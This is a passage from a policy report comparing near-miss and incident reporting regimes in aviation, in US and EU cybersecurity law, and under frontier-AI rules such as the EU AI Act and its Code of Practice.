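- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
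- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The FAA also promises not to seek the reports from NASA or use them as evidence in enforcement cases, unless a report is about an accident or a crime.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. By April 2026, it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had received over 2.3 million in total. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695, private and other general-aviation pilots 1,418, and flight attendants 1,302. The system has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts. NASA warns in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

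### Reports to employers and data from routine flights

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program, through which employees report mistakes and hazards to their company. The airline sets up the program by agreement with the FAA and usually a union, and a committee with a member from each side reviews the reports. The company can forward them to NASA so that employees also qualify for the penalty waiver (Koteskey and Hooey, 2024, *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events*).

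Smaller operators can join a shared programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs one that received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Several crew members can report the same event, so investigators can compare their accounts.

These programmes still depend on someone noticing a mistake and deciding to report it. Flight Operational Quality Assurance instead uses software to search recordings of routine flights for signs of trouble, such as an approach that was too fast or too low. It could detect the descent towards the mountain even if the pilot never mentioned it. The airline can also calculate how often low approaches happen, because it has data on the flights without them. For AI, the closest equivalent is a developer searching its usage data for failures that no user has reported.

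| US programme | Who supplies the data | Who can identify the crew | How the FAA limits punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Any individual | NASA, until it returns the strip | No fine or suspension if the pilot meets the conditions |
| Employee reporting | Employees of participating companies | The company and the review committee | Normally no penalty over a report that the committee accepts |
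| Flight-data analysis | Participating airlines | A few authorised people at the airline | No use of the data in enforcement, except over criminal or deliberate acts |

### Keeping voluntary data confidential

Airlines would have less reason to share these data with the FAA if journalists or competitors could obtain them through a public-records request. Section 40123 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, bars the FAA from disclosing voluntary safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would be likely to discourage people from providing useful information of that type, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's safety responsibilities.

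The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) implements this statute as Part 193 of the agency's rules. The FAA designates the programmes whose data qualify for protection, but it can still release information for a criminal investigation or to correct a continuing danger. In 2024 Congress extended the statute's ban to outside organisations that receive data from the FAA. It also told the FAA to review Part 193 within 180 days to make sure the rules covered employee reports and flight data.

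Section 40123 restricts what the FAA and those it shares data with may disclose, but it doesn't clearly stop a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copy. In 2006 a Comair flight took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 people. A federal court ordered Comair to give the victims' lawyers reports from its employee programme, although a federal court in Florida had recognised a limited privilege for such reports in 1997.

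### Europe's compulsory reports

The EU's Regulation 376/2014 requires much more reporting than US law does. Pilots, air traffic controllers, maintenance engineers and other aviation staff must report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They must report within 72 hours, usually to their employer, which then has another 72 hours to notify the national authority. The pilot who nearly hit the mountain would almost certainly have to report the incident. Companies and authorities must also accept voluntary reports of other hazards.

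The regulation protects both kinds of report. National databases cannot contain the names of the people involved, and authorities cannot use the information to assign blame. Governments generally cannot bring proceedings over an unintentional violation they learned about only from a report, although national criminal law still applies. Employers cannot punish staff for honest mistakes that they report. This protection, called "just culture" in the regulation, does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

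Denmark adopted a similar combination earlier. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory and confidential, and gave people who reported protection from punishment. Reports from Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Controllers may also have started reporting less serious events, and the law strengthened the duty and the protection together, so the increase doesn't show how much each contributed. But the increase is good evidence that compulsory reporting need not make people secretive if the law also protects them.

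### Does protection work without compulsion?

In American aviation, a statutory permission with strong protections seems to have been enough to obtain near-miss data without a duty to report. NASA receives more than 100,000 voluntary reports a year, and airlines analyse flight data under voluntary programmes.

The main reply is that these programmes operate inside a compulsory system. An airline needs an FAA certificate to fly passengers, and the FAA inspects airlines regularly. Under safety-management rules, airlines must also look for hazards, monitor their operations and run a confidential reporting system for employees. An airline can therefore decline to join a particular programme but must still monitor safety. In 2024 the FAA extended these rules to charter operators and some manufacturers, and that expansion was still under way in 2026, according to ACSF's *Air Charter Safety Foundation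 Releases 2026 ASAP Mid-Year Review* (2026).

The FAA's safety-management rules for airlines can't explain most of the reporting. The FAA issued them in 2015 and gave airlines until 2018 to comply, but NASA received 90,100 reports in 2014, compared with 107,879 in 2019. Private pilots, who don't work under those rules, also send NASA many reports.

Licensing is harder to rule out because every pilot in these figures was subject to it. The waiver also depends on licensing, since a promise not to suspend a licence means little unless the FAA could otherwise suspend it. Reporting to NASA's system is voluntary, but the system relies on pilots' duty to obey the flying rules.

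Voluntary reporting can depend as much on protection from an employer as on protection from a regulator. In 2008, American Airlines' reporting programme for pilots lapsed after the company and the union failed to agree on how far it should protect pilots from discipline. The FAA continued to license and inspect the airline, but that oversight alone was not enough to keep the programme running, and it stopped until the two sides reached a new agreement.

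ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) argues that crews disclose more, including their own errors, when reports don't lead to enforcement. That is plausible, but ACSF runs a non-punitive programme itself and doesn't compare it with a punitive one. Totals of voluntary reports are also hard to interpret. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, or that fewer people may have been reporting.

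Companies can also abuse leniency. The FAA runs a separate programme that spares an airline a fine if it promptly discloses and corrects its own violation, which makes it the closest aviation model for an AI company that reports itself. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then flew them on another 1,451 flights before inspecting them, with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to make inspectors verify that airlines fix the causes of the violations they disclose, and check that nobody has already found or disclosed a violation with the same cause. These requirements appear in the notes to the U.S. Code.

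Good data don't help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that commercial aircraft and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. The Boeing Center for Aviation and Aerospace Safety is studying why the industry missed the warning signs.

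### How AI companies differ from airlines

An engineer at an AI company doesn't need a licence, so a regulator can't encourage her to report a near miss by offering to waive a suspension. She is more likely to worry about being fired or breaching a confidentiality agreement. A version of NASA's system for AI would therefore need to protect her mainly from her employer. A company would gain from a promise of leniency only if the law already punished the failure it was reporting.

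Pilots also have a personal reason to care about safety because they are on the plane, whereas an AI developer's staff usually aren't the people who get hurt. After a crash, an airline has to answer publicly for the warnings it missed, but a chatbot's bad advice may never become public.

Anonymity would also be harder to preserve for AI. NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report about a common aircraft at a busy airport and still leave a useful account. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a detailed description of an unusual model could reveal its developer.

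A written account may also not be enough to explain a failure by an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions with limited supervision. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to identify what a report on an agent's security failure should contain. Their list includes the messages the agent exchanged, the tools it used and what it read from or wrote to its memory. These records can expose users' secrets, and removing the secrets may also remove the evidence of what went wrong.

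Trout and colleagues propose that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) run a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents. NIST sets technical standards and doesn't punish AI companies, so it could offer some of the independence that NASA offers pilots. But NIST might have to keep the original logs so that investigators could reproduce a failure, and a court could then order it to hand them over. NASA largely avoids this risk by destroying its originals.

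## Cybersecurity: from voluntary sharing to mandatory reports

The best test of the argument for legal duties would compare voluntary sharing with mandatory reporting, and US cybersecurity law comes close to allowing that comparison. In 2015 Congress permitted companies to share information about cyberattacks and protected those that did. In 2022 it passed a second law that will require many of them to report attacks. The comparison is incomplete because the two laws cover different information and the reporting duty had not taken effect by November 2026. But the first law has been in force long enough to show what permission and protection can achieve when companies want each other's warnings but may not want to admit their own breaches.

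Suppose a nurse at an Ohio hospital types her password into a fake login page. The attacker uses it to enter the network, locks the patient records and demands a ransom. Other hospitals need the address of the fake page quickly so they can block it. The government also wants to know how one stolen password gave access to the whole network, which is more embarrassing for the hospital to explain.

### Why antitrust guidance was not enough

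Before 2014, businesses worried that warning one another about attacks might break antitrust law, as Inside Privacy's *DOJ and FTC Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* recounts. On 10 April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC responded with a joint statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* summarises their reasoning that threat information is highly technical, unlike current prices or output, and that sharing it can benefit consumers by reducing costs.

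The 2014 antitrust policy statement left most of the legal risk of sharing in place. It offered no liability protection or safe harbor, and Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) identifies that gap as a main reason companies supported legislation. Agency guidance also doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The statement did nothing to reduce liability under privacy laws either, as Braverman pointed out in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* (2014). A month later, the Justice Department published its view that the Stored Communications Act lets companies give the government aggregate data that reveal no message contents, but a court could have disagreed.

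### What the 2015 Act permits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers two kinds of information. A "cyber threat indicator" describes a threat, such as a malicious web address, a method of getting past a security control or a flaw in a piece of software. A "defensive measure" is a way to detect or stop an attack, such as a rule that blocks the address. Companies may share both with the government and with one another, and the Act deals with each of the main legal obstacles:

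| Obstacle | What the Act does | Where the protection stops |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Allows the sharing despite any other law | The company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat |
| Competition law | Exempts the exchange of threat information, and help in dealing with a threat | Price-fixing, boycotts and exchanges of customer lists remain illegal |
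| Liability | Tells courts to dismiss lawsuits over the sharing | Patients can still sue the hospital over the attack itself |
| Secrecy | Exempts the information from public-records requests and preserves trade secrets and legal privilege | The government may use it for cybersecurity, to prevent serious harm and to prosecute certain crimes |
| Regulation | Bars governments from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | Agencies may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules |

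The Ohio hospital could therefore send its competitors the address of the fake page and a copy of the attacker's software, but it would have to remove the name of a patient whose record was open at the time. To get immunity for sharing with the government, it would generally have to use the channel run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

The first row matters most for the argument about duties because it shows that Congress lifted a federal privacy ban without compelling anyone to share. The Act permits sharing "notwithstanding" other laws, so it overrides the Stored Communications Act for threat indicators. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a commentary from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls that wording, together with the Act's override of state law, critical to giving companies confidence.

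The Act also makes sharing explicitly voluntary. It gives federal agencies no power to demand information, and a company that chooses not to participate incurs no liability. The government may not make its warnings conditional on receiving information in return, so a company can receive everyone else's indicators without contributing any. Private groups can set stricter rules. The Cyber Threat Alliance, an association of security companies, requires its members to contribute.

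It is uncertain how much of AI the Act covers. The Congressional Research Service briefing *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that the Act doesn't specifically address AI. A jailbreak used to steal data might count as a method of getting past a security control, but a chatbot's bad medical advice almost certainly doesn't count as a cybersecurity threat. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would benefit from an update to include distillation.

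### How much companies shared

The Act required DHS to build a system for receiving threat information. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which shares its initials with the Act, runs the result, called Automated Indicator Sharing. Participants connect their security equipment to a server, and indicators pass between machines in real time and at no charge. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, tracks its use:

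| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

Two participants account for most of the swings in volume. A federal agency that had shared about nine million indicators left the program, and the total fell sharply in 2022. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined and began passing on indicators from its customers. That year it supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the collection reserved for federal agencies. Without it, the 2024 total would probably have been below two million.

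The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general blames CISA for doing too little to recruit new participants and keep existing ones. Legal risk is a poor explanation for the fall, because the Act's protections were in force throughout. The largest participant to leave was also a federal agency, which had little reason to fear an antitrust suit. The episode illustrates that legal permission to share data removes a reason to stay away, but doesn't make a program worth joining.

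The quality of the shared information may be part of the problem. An earlier review (DHS OIG, 2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information it shared. A long list of addresses that attackers have already abandoned takes up a security team's time without protecting anyone. The private participants who spoke to the inspector general in 2025 called the system useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 invited to comment replied, and satisfied users may have been more likely to answer.

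These figures also cover only one channel. Some participants are industry associations that pass warnings on to many companies, and companies exchange a great deal by email, in meetings and through private groups. GAO, which audits for Congress, concludes in *Cybersecurity* (2025) that the Act has helped information sharing, and notes that companies and other outside organisations had no readily available way to share threat information before it. In a commentary, Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecoms networks. The FBI has praised the companies' cooperation in that case, which took place under the Act, but the companies may have helped without it.

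The Act's privacy record is good so far. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which combines reviews by seven inspectors general, found no case in 2023 or 2024 in which the agencies shared unrelated personal information. The agencies also received no notices that anyone had failed to remove such information. But privacy is easier to protect when sharing threat indicators than when sharing chat logs, because a malicious web address is useful without the name of the person who clicked on it.

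### What happened when the protections lapsed

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to expire after ten years, and it has since struggled to renew it:

- On 30 September 2025 the Act expired as the federal government was about to shut down.
- On 12 November, the law that ended the shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026.
- It then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026, backdated to the original expiry.
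- A stopgap funding measure then moved the date to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't accept a long renewal of the Act without new limits on government pressure on social media companies, an issue that has little to do with how sharing works. The House's version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate's version would not (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). On 4 December, renewal was still undecided, and the Act was due to expire for a third time a week later.

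The lapses removed legal protection for sharing but did not ban anything that had been legal before 2015. In *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015’s Lapse?*, Morrison Foerster advised companies that they could keep sharing, but should do so with a lawyer's guidance and record their reasons. The lapses are therefore a natural test of how much the legal protection matters. The Congressional Research Service had warned that without the Act, companies might share less, and that private exchanges and the market for security services "may collapse".

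Daniel, whose members share threat information every day, described a much milder effect in October 2026. He had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year without a long-term law, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share and others from sharing more. This is one person's impression, and his members were the companies least likely to stop because they had already committed to sharing. His remark about newcomers is harder to check, because companies that never join leave no record of their reasons.

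A fall in sharing would also be difficult to measure. Cyber warnings travel through many private channels, whereas companies sent all their abuse reports to one place, so NCMEC could count them before and after Europe's scanning rules changed. The first lapse coincided almost exactly with the government shutdown, so a drop in reports to federal agencies might only have reflected absent staff. Daniel noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the year, but attributed this to cuts to funding and staff.

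Even a careful measurement of these lapses would understate the effect of losing the Act permanently. The first gap lasted about six weeks and the second only a few days. Companies had reason to expect a renewal, since most of Congress favoured one, and a proposal to backdate the protection was circulating during the first gap. A security team wouldn't dismantle a working exchange over six uncertain weeks, but its lawyers might insist on doing so after several years without protection and perhaps an expensive lawsuit.

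### Why Congress added a duty

Two attacks showed the limits of a voluntary system. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, whose products many government agencies used. The public learned of the campaign because FireEye, a security company, found intruders in its own network and chose to disclose the breach. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast. The company told the FBI but did not contact CISA, as CISA's acting director later told senators.

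The 2015 Act's protections were available in both cases. FireEye's decision shows that some companies will report attacks when the law permits but doesn't require it. Colonial's case is more ambiguous, since the company did inform part of the government, and better coordination between agencies would have solved much of the problem. But when reporting is voluntary, the government can't tell whether a drop in reports reflects fewer attacks or less reporting. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) describes the resulting law's purpose as giving the government a clearer picture of threats to US networks.

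The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (the 2022 Act) will apply to organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and finance. It sets two deadlines:

1. An organisation must report a serious cyberattack to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened.
2. If the organisation pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours.

The organisation must also send an update when it learns something substantially new, and must preserve the relevant data. The report must cover how the attack worked, which weaknesses the attacker exploited, what defences were in place and what damage resulted. The Ohio hospital would therefore have to disclose its weaknesses and defences, the details it had least reason to share voluntarily.

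None of this was binding yet in November 2026. CISA proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and estimated that they would cover more than 316,000 organisations. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that many commenters wanted a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline to finish the rule. It sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

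A voluntary law can start working sooner than a mandatory one. CISA launched its automated sharing system within months of the 2015 Act, whereas companies had filed no compulsory reports under the 2022 duty after more than four years. Much of the delay comes from having to define who must report and what counts as serious, which a voluntary law can let companies decide.

### Protection for those who report, and subpoenas for those who don't

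Congress protected companies from being sued merely for submitting a compulsory report. A court can't admit the report as evidence, and a plaintiff's lawyer can't demand it or any drafts written solely to prepare it. The 2015 Act has no equally explicit bar. The protection for compulsory reports doesn't cover original records, so a patient suing the Ohio hospital could still obtain its network logs and question its engineers.

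The report is also exempt from public-records requests, and submitting it doesn't waive legal privilege. Regulators can't penalise the company using information obtained solely from the report, unless they accept the report as a way of meeting their own requirements. When CISA warns other companies, it must conceal the victim's identity.

This avoids the result in the Kentucky hospital case, where the hospital lost its protection because it had a legal duty to keep the record. The 2022 Act gives the same protection to reports that organisations submit voluntarily, so a small clinic outside the scope of the duty could report the same attack on the same terms. Congress evidently made reporting mandatory because it doubted that protection alone would bring in enough reports.

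If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can force the issue in stages:

1. The agency asks the company for information.
2. If it has no adequate answer after 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena.
3. If the company ignores the subpoena, the agency can refer the matter to the Attorney General, who can sue to enforce it.
4. A court can then punish continued refusal as contempt.

The Act sets no fixed fine for missing the deadline, and the greater pressure to report comes from the protections a company loses if CISA has to subpoena it. CISA can pass information it gets through a subpoena to regulators and prosecutors if it may justify a penalty or a criminal case, and under the proposed rule the usual protections don't cover a company's response to a subpoena. A company that expects the attack to become known is therefore better off reporting it on time. The pressure is much weaker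 if the company is confident it can keep the attack secret, because CISA can't issue a subpoena about an attack it doesn't know about.

The 2022 reporting duty gives access to less data than the 2015 permission in one respect. It expressly does not authorize online services to disclose anything the Stored Communications Act protects. A cloud company reporting an attack on its email service would have to leave out customers' messages unless an existing exception applied. Under the 2015 Act, the same company could share a malicious message as a threat indicator even if the Stored Communications Act would otherwise prohibit it. The argument for legal duties rests on the assumption that they override privacy law, but in this case Congress gave that effect only to the permission.

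### Europe's staged reports

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive of 2022, already requires reports in the countries that have put it into national law. Member states had until October 2024 to do so, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully complied. The directive covers most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, banking and cloud computing.

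Article 23 applies when an incident has a significant impact on an organisation's services. This includes incidents that have caused severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people, and also those capable of doing so. If the hospital were in Germany, it would report in stages to the national authority or to a national team of incident responders:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack, it sends an early warning stating whether it suspects a crime and whether other countries might be affected.
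2. Within 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification with a first assessment of the severity and, where available, technical signs that others can look for.
3. The authority can ask for updates in the meantime.
4. Within a month of the fuller notification, it sends a final report on the probable cause, the damage and the repairs. If the attack is still going on, it sends a progress report and follows up later.

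Splitting the report this way eases the conflict between speed and detail. After a day, the hospital knows that its records are locked but may not know why. If there were only one deadline, setting it early would force the hospital to guess at the cause, while setting it late would leave other hospitals exposed. The authority must also reply, within 24 hours of the early warning if possible, and offer guidance if the hospital asks. This help gives companies a reason to report besides fear of a fine.

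The directive's maximum fine for the most important organisations is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive protects companies less than the 2022 Act does. Under Article 23, notifying alone doesn't increase a company's liability, but the directive doesn't prevent the report from being used in court. The authority that receives the report may be the same one that inspects the hospital's security.

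NIS2 makes reporting true near misses voluntary. It defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised a system but was prevented or did not materialise. Under Article 30, reporting one can't create obligations that the organisation would not otherwise have had. This addresses a version of the Frontier Model Forum's worry that a company might trigger new duties by being open.

Recital 121, in the directive's explanatory preamble, states that handling personal data to keep networks secure "could be considered to be lawful" under the GDPR as compliance with a legal obligation. It also names legitimate interests as a possible basis, including for voluntary notifications and information-sharing arrangements. The data include IP addresses, email addresses and time stamps.

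EU legislators described a lawful route for each kind of disclosure, but a legal duty gives the company more certainty. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, and this one uses the cautious word "could", so a company still has to check that its particular disclosure qualifies. The recital's examples also involve far less intimate data than a conversation about someone's heart medicine.

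### What each kind of law obtains

| | 2015 Act (voluntary) | 2022 Act (not yet in effect) | NIS2, Article 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anyone who chooses to take part; 105 participants in the automated system in 2024 | An estimated 316,000 organisations, for serious attacks only | Most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, for significant incidents |
| Speed | Possible within seconds, with no deadline | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom payment | 24 hours, 72 hours and one month |
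| Detail | Technical signs of a threat, often with nothing about the victim | Causes, defences and damage | Little at first, then probable cause and damage |
| Who receives it | Companies and government agencies | CISA, which can warn others | A national authority or response team |
| Main protection | Immunity for sharing, an antitrust exemption and limits on regulators | Immunity for reporting, a bar on use as evidence and limits on regulators | No added liability for the act of notifying |

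The Congressional Research Service describes the two American laws as working in tandem. Sharing under the 2015 Act is continuous and goes in every direction, so it can stop an attack before it succeeds. The 2022 Act requires occasional reports to the government after the damage is done. The Ohio hospital's competitors need the address of the fake page today, so a report that reaches the government in three days can't replace a direct warning. A stream of web addresses, however, doesn't show how many hospitals paid ransoms last year.

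A jailbreak resembles a cybersecurity threat indicator, because other AI developers can use a description of it immediately. The cause of a serious AI failure is more like the contents of an incident report. Experience in cybersecurity suggests that companies will share information of the first kind when the law merely permits it, at least if enough of them find the exchange useful. For the second kind, the United States has a detailed incident-reporting statute, but it has not yet produced results.

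Better forms can improve reports under either type of law. In November 2026 CISA revised its voluntary form for reporting incidents. Companies now use it to report what kind of attack occurred and to describe the attacker's behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. According to Mascellino, the agency expects that consistent answers will help it recognise when incidents that look unrelated belong to a single campaign. Usage figures from AI companies are not comparable in this way. But CISA gets comparable answers only from the companies that choose to fill in the form.

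Congress could also amend the 2015 Act to require sharing. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers might require only certain organisations to share threat indicators, such as security firms and cloud providers that already gather them from many customers. A single platform supplied most of the indicators in 2024, which makes this narrower duty more attractive than a duty on everyone. It would also protect the program against the sudden departure of a major contributor, which voluntary sharing can't prevent. The risk is that companies required to share would send everything they had, and the program's managers have already struggled to improve the quality of the information it distributes.

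## The duties that now bind frontier AI developers, and what each one opens

The EU's AI Act has required the largest AI developers to report serious incidents since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has required reports since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws give governments information about severe events but much less about near misses, and none requires developers to send anyone regular figures on how people use their models.

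### Separate EU duties for models and systems

The AI Act distinguishes a model from the systems that companies build with it. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those powerful enough to cause serious, large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI companies' staff, a company that has deployed such a model in the EU must comply unless it gets a waiver from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

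Articles 72 and 73 apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The company that sells the system under its own name has these duties, even if another company trained the model inside it.

Both reporting duties use the Act's definition of a serious incident, which appears with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

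- someone's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A hiring tool that rejects people because of their names would probably qualify, because EU law against discrimination protects a fundamental right. Neither article requires a company to report a near miss by itself, because a near miss would not qualify.

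Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring the collection of usage data. It requires the seller of a high-risk system to gather and analyse information about the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 26 requires businesses that use the system to monitor it and pass relevant information to the seller. Makers of medical devices lack that help because their customers can refuse to answer questions. However, the seller keeps the information it collects, and a regulator usually has to ask for it.

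Sellers and business users must also keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues see two gaps in this rule for AI agents. The Act doesn't specify that logs must record which tools an agent used or what it wrote to its memory. And if an attacker corrupts that memory gradually, the change may go unnoticed until the early logs have been deleted.

The EU's high-risk rules have little effect yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The reporting duty in Article 73 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but the regulation postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which company Article 73 could bind.

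Systems already on sale by then will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer's biased hiring tool could therefore remain exempt for years.

The guidance is also unfinished. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) as a draft after the postponement. The draft describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should help authorities notice harmful patterns. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires.

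### How a voluntary code gives a binding duty its deadlines

Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", which doesn't tell them whether to report tomorrow or next month. The deadlines come from a document that nobody has to sign, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted. It works with the Act as follows:

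1. Article 55 creates the duty, and the Commission can fine a company that breaches it.
2. The Act allows a developer to rely on an approved code to demonstrate that it complies.
3. A developer that signs the Code commits to specific deadlines and to specific contents for its reports.
4. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duty and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it. Commission guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote warn that such companies may receive more requests for information.

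OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's chapter on safety and security, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Meta declined to sign the chapter. It must still report without undue delay, but it has not agreed to do so within a fixed number of days.

| What the AI led to | Code of Practice, for models | Article 73, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
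| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's trained parameters | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

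Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. The initial report covers the harm and the chain of events. The company updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including what the model produced, what the user typed and which safeguards failed. The company keeps its records for at least five years.

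The AI Office can learn of near misses in two ways. A serious-incident report should include data on near misses that seem connected to the incident. Signatories also give the Office a "Model Report", which explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if near misses materially undermine that explanation. Companies can keep other near misses internal.

Unlike Article 55, the Code cannot serve as a legal obligation under the GDPR, because companies choose whether to sign it. If the Code goes further than Article 55, a company needs another lawful basis for any personal data in the additional material. This could happen with cyberattacks. The Code gives them their own deadline, but the Act's definition takes priority and covers them only if they lead to one of the listed harms.

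The Code avoids a direct conflict with other EU law by allowing companies to redact their reports as far as that law requires. The AI Office may therefore receive an analysis of a failure without the messages that would explain it. The problem is worse for health data and other sensitive information, because Article 55 doesn't expressly provide the separate exception that the GDPR requires.

In July 2026, EU legislators wrote such an exception for a different purpose. Their amendments allow companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary, even if they have no duty to look for bias. But the exception's safeguards forbid companies from passing the data to anyone else.

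### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 allows the Commission to request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself, with access that can extend to the source code. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

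For a year, developers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers on 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement also depends on staff, and shortly before the powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

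Article 91 covers more than incidents, so the Commission could ask for usage statistics if it needed them to judge whether a developer had assessed its risks properly. The first requests cover security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used", according to a speech by the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, quoted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). But asking how a company monitors use is different from obtaining the results of that monitoring. Each request must also state its purpose, so Article 91 suits occasional questions better than a continuing supply of data.

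The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office similar powers over most systems that a developer builds on its own model. If such a system is high-risk, the developer reports serious incidents to the Office, which informs the national authority. The Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to preserve data. It can ask for information in two ways:

- **By simple request.** The company may refuse, but if it answers, the answer must be correct.
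- **By formal decision.** The company must answer, and the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it does.

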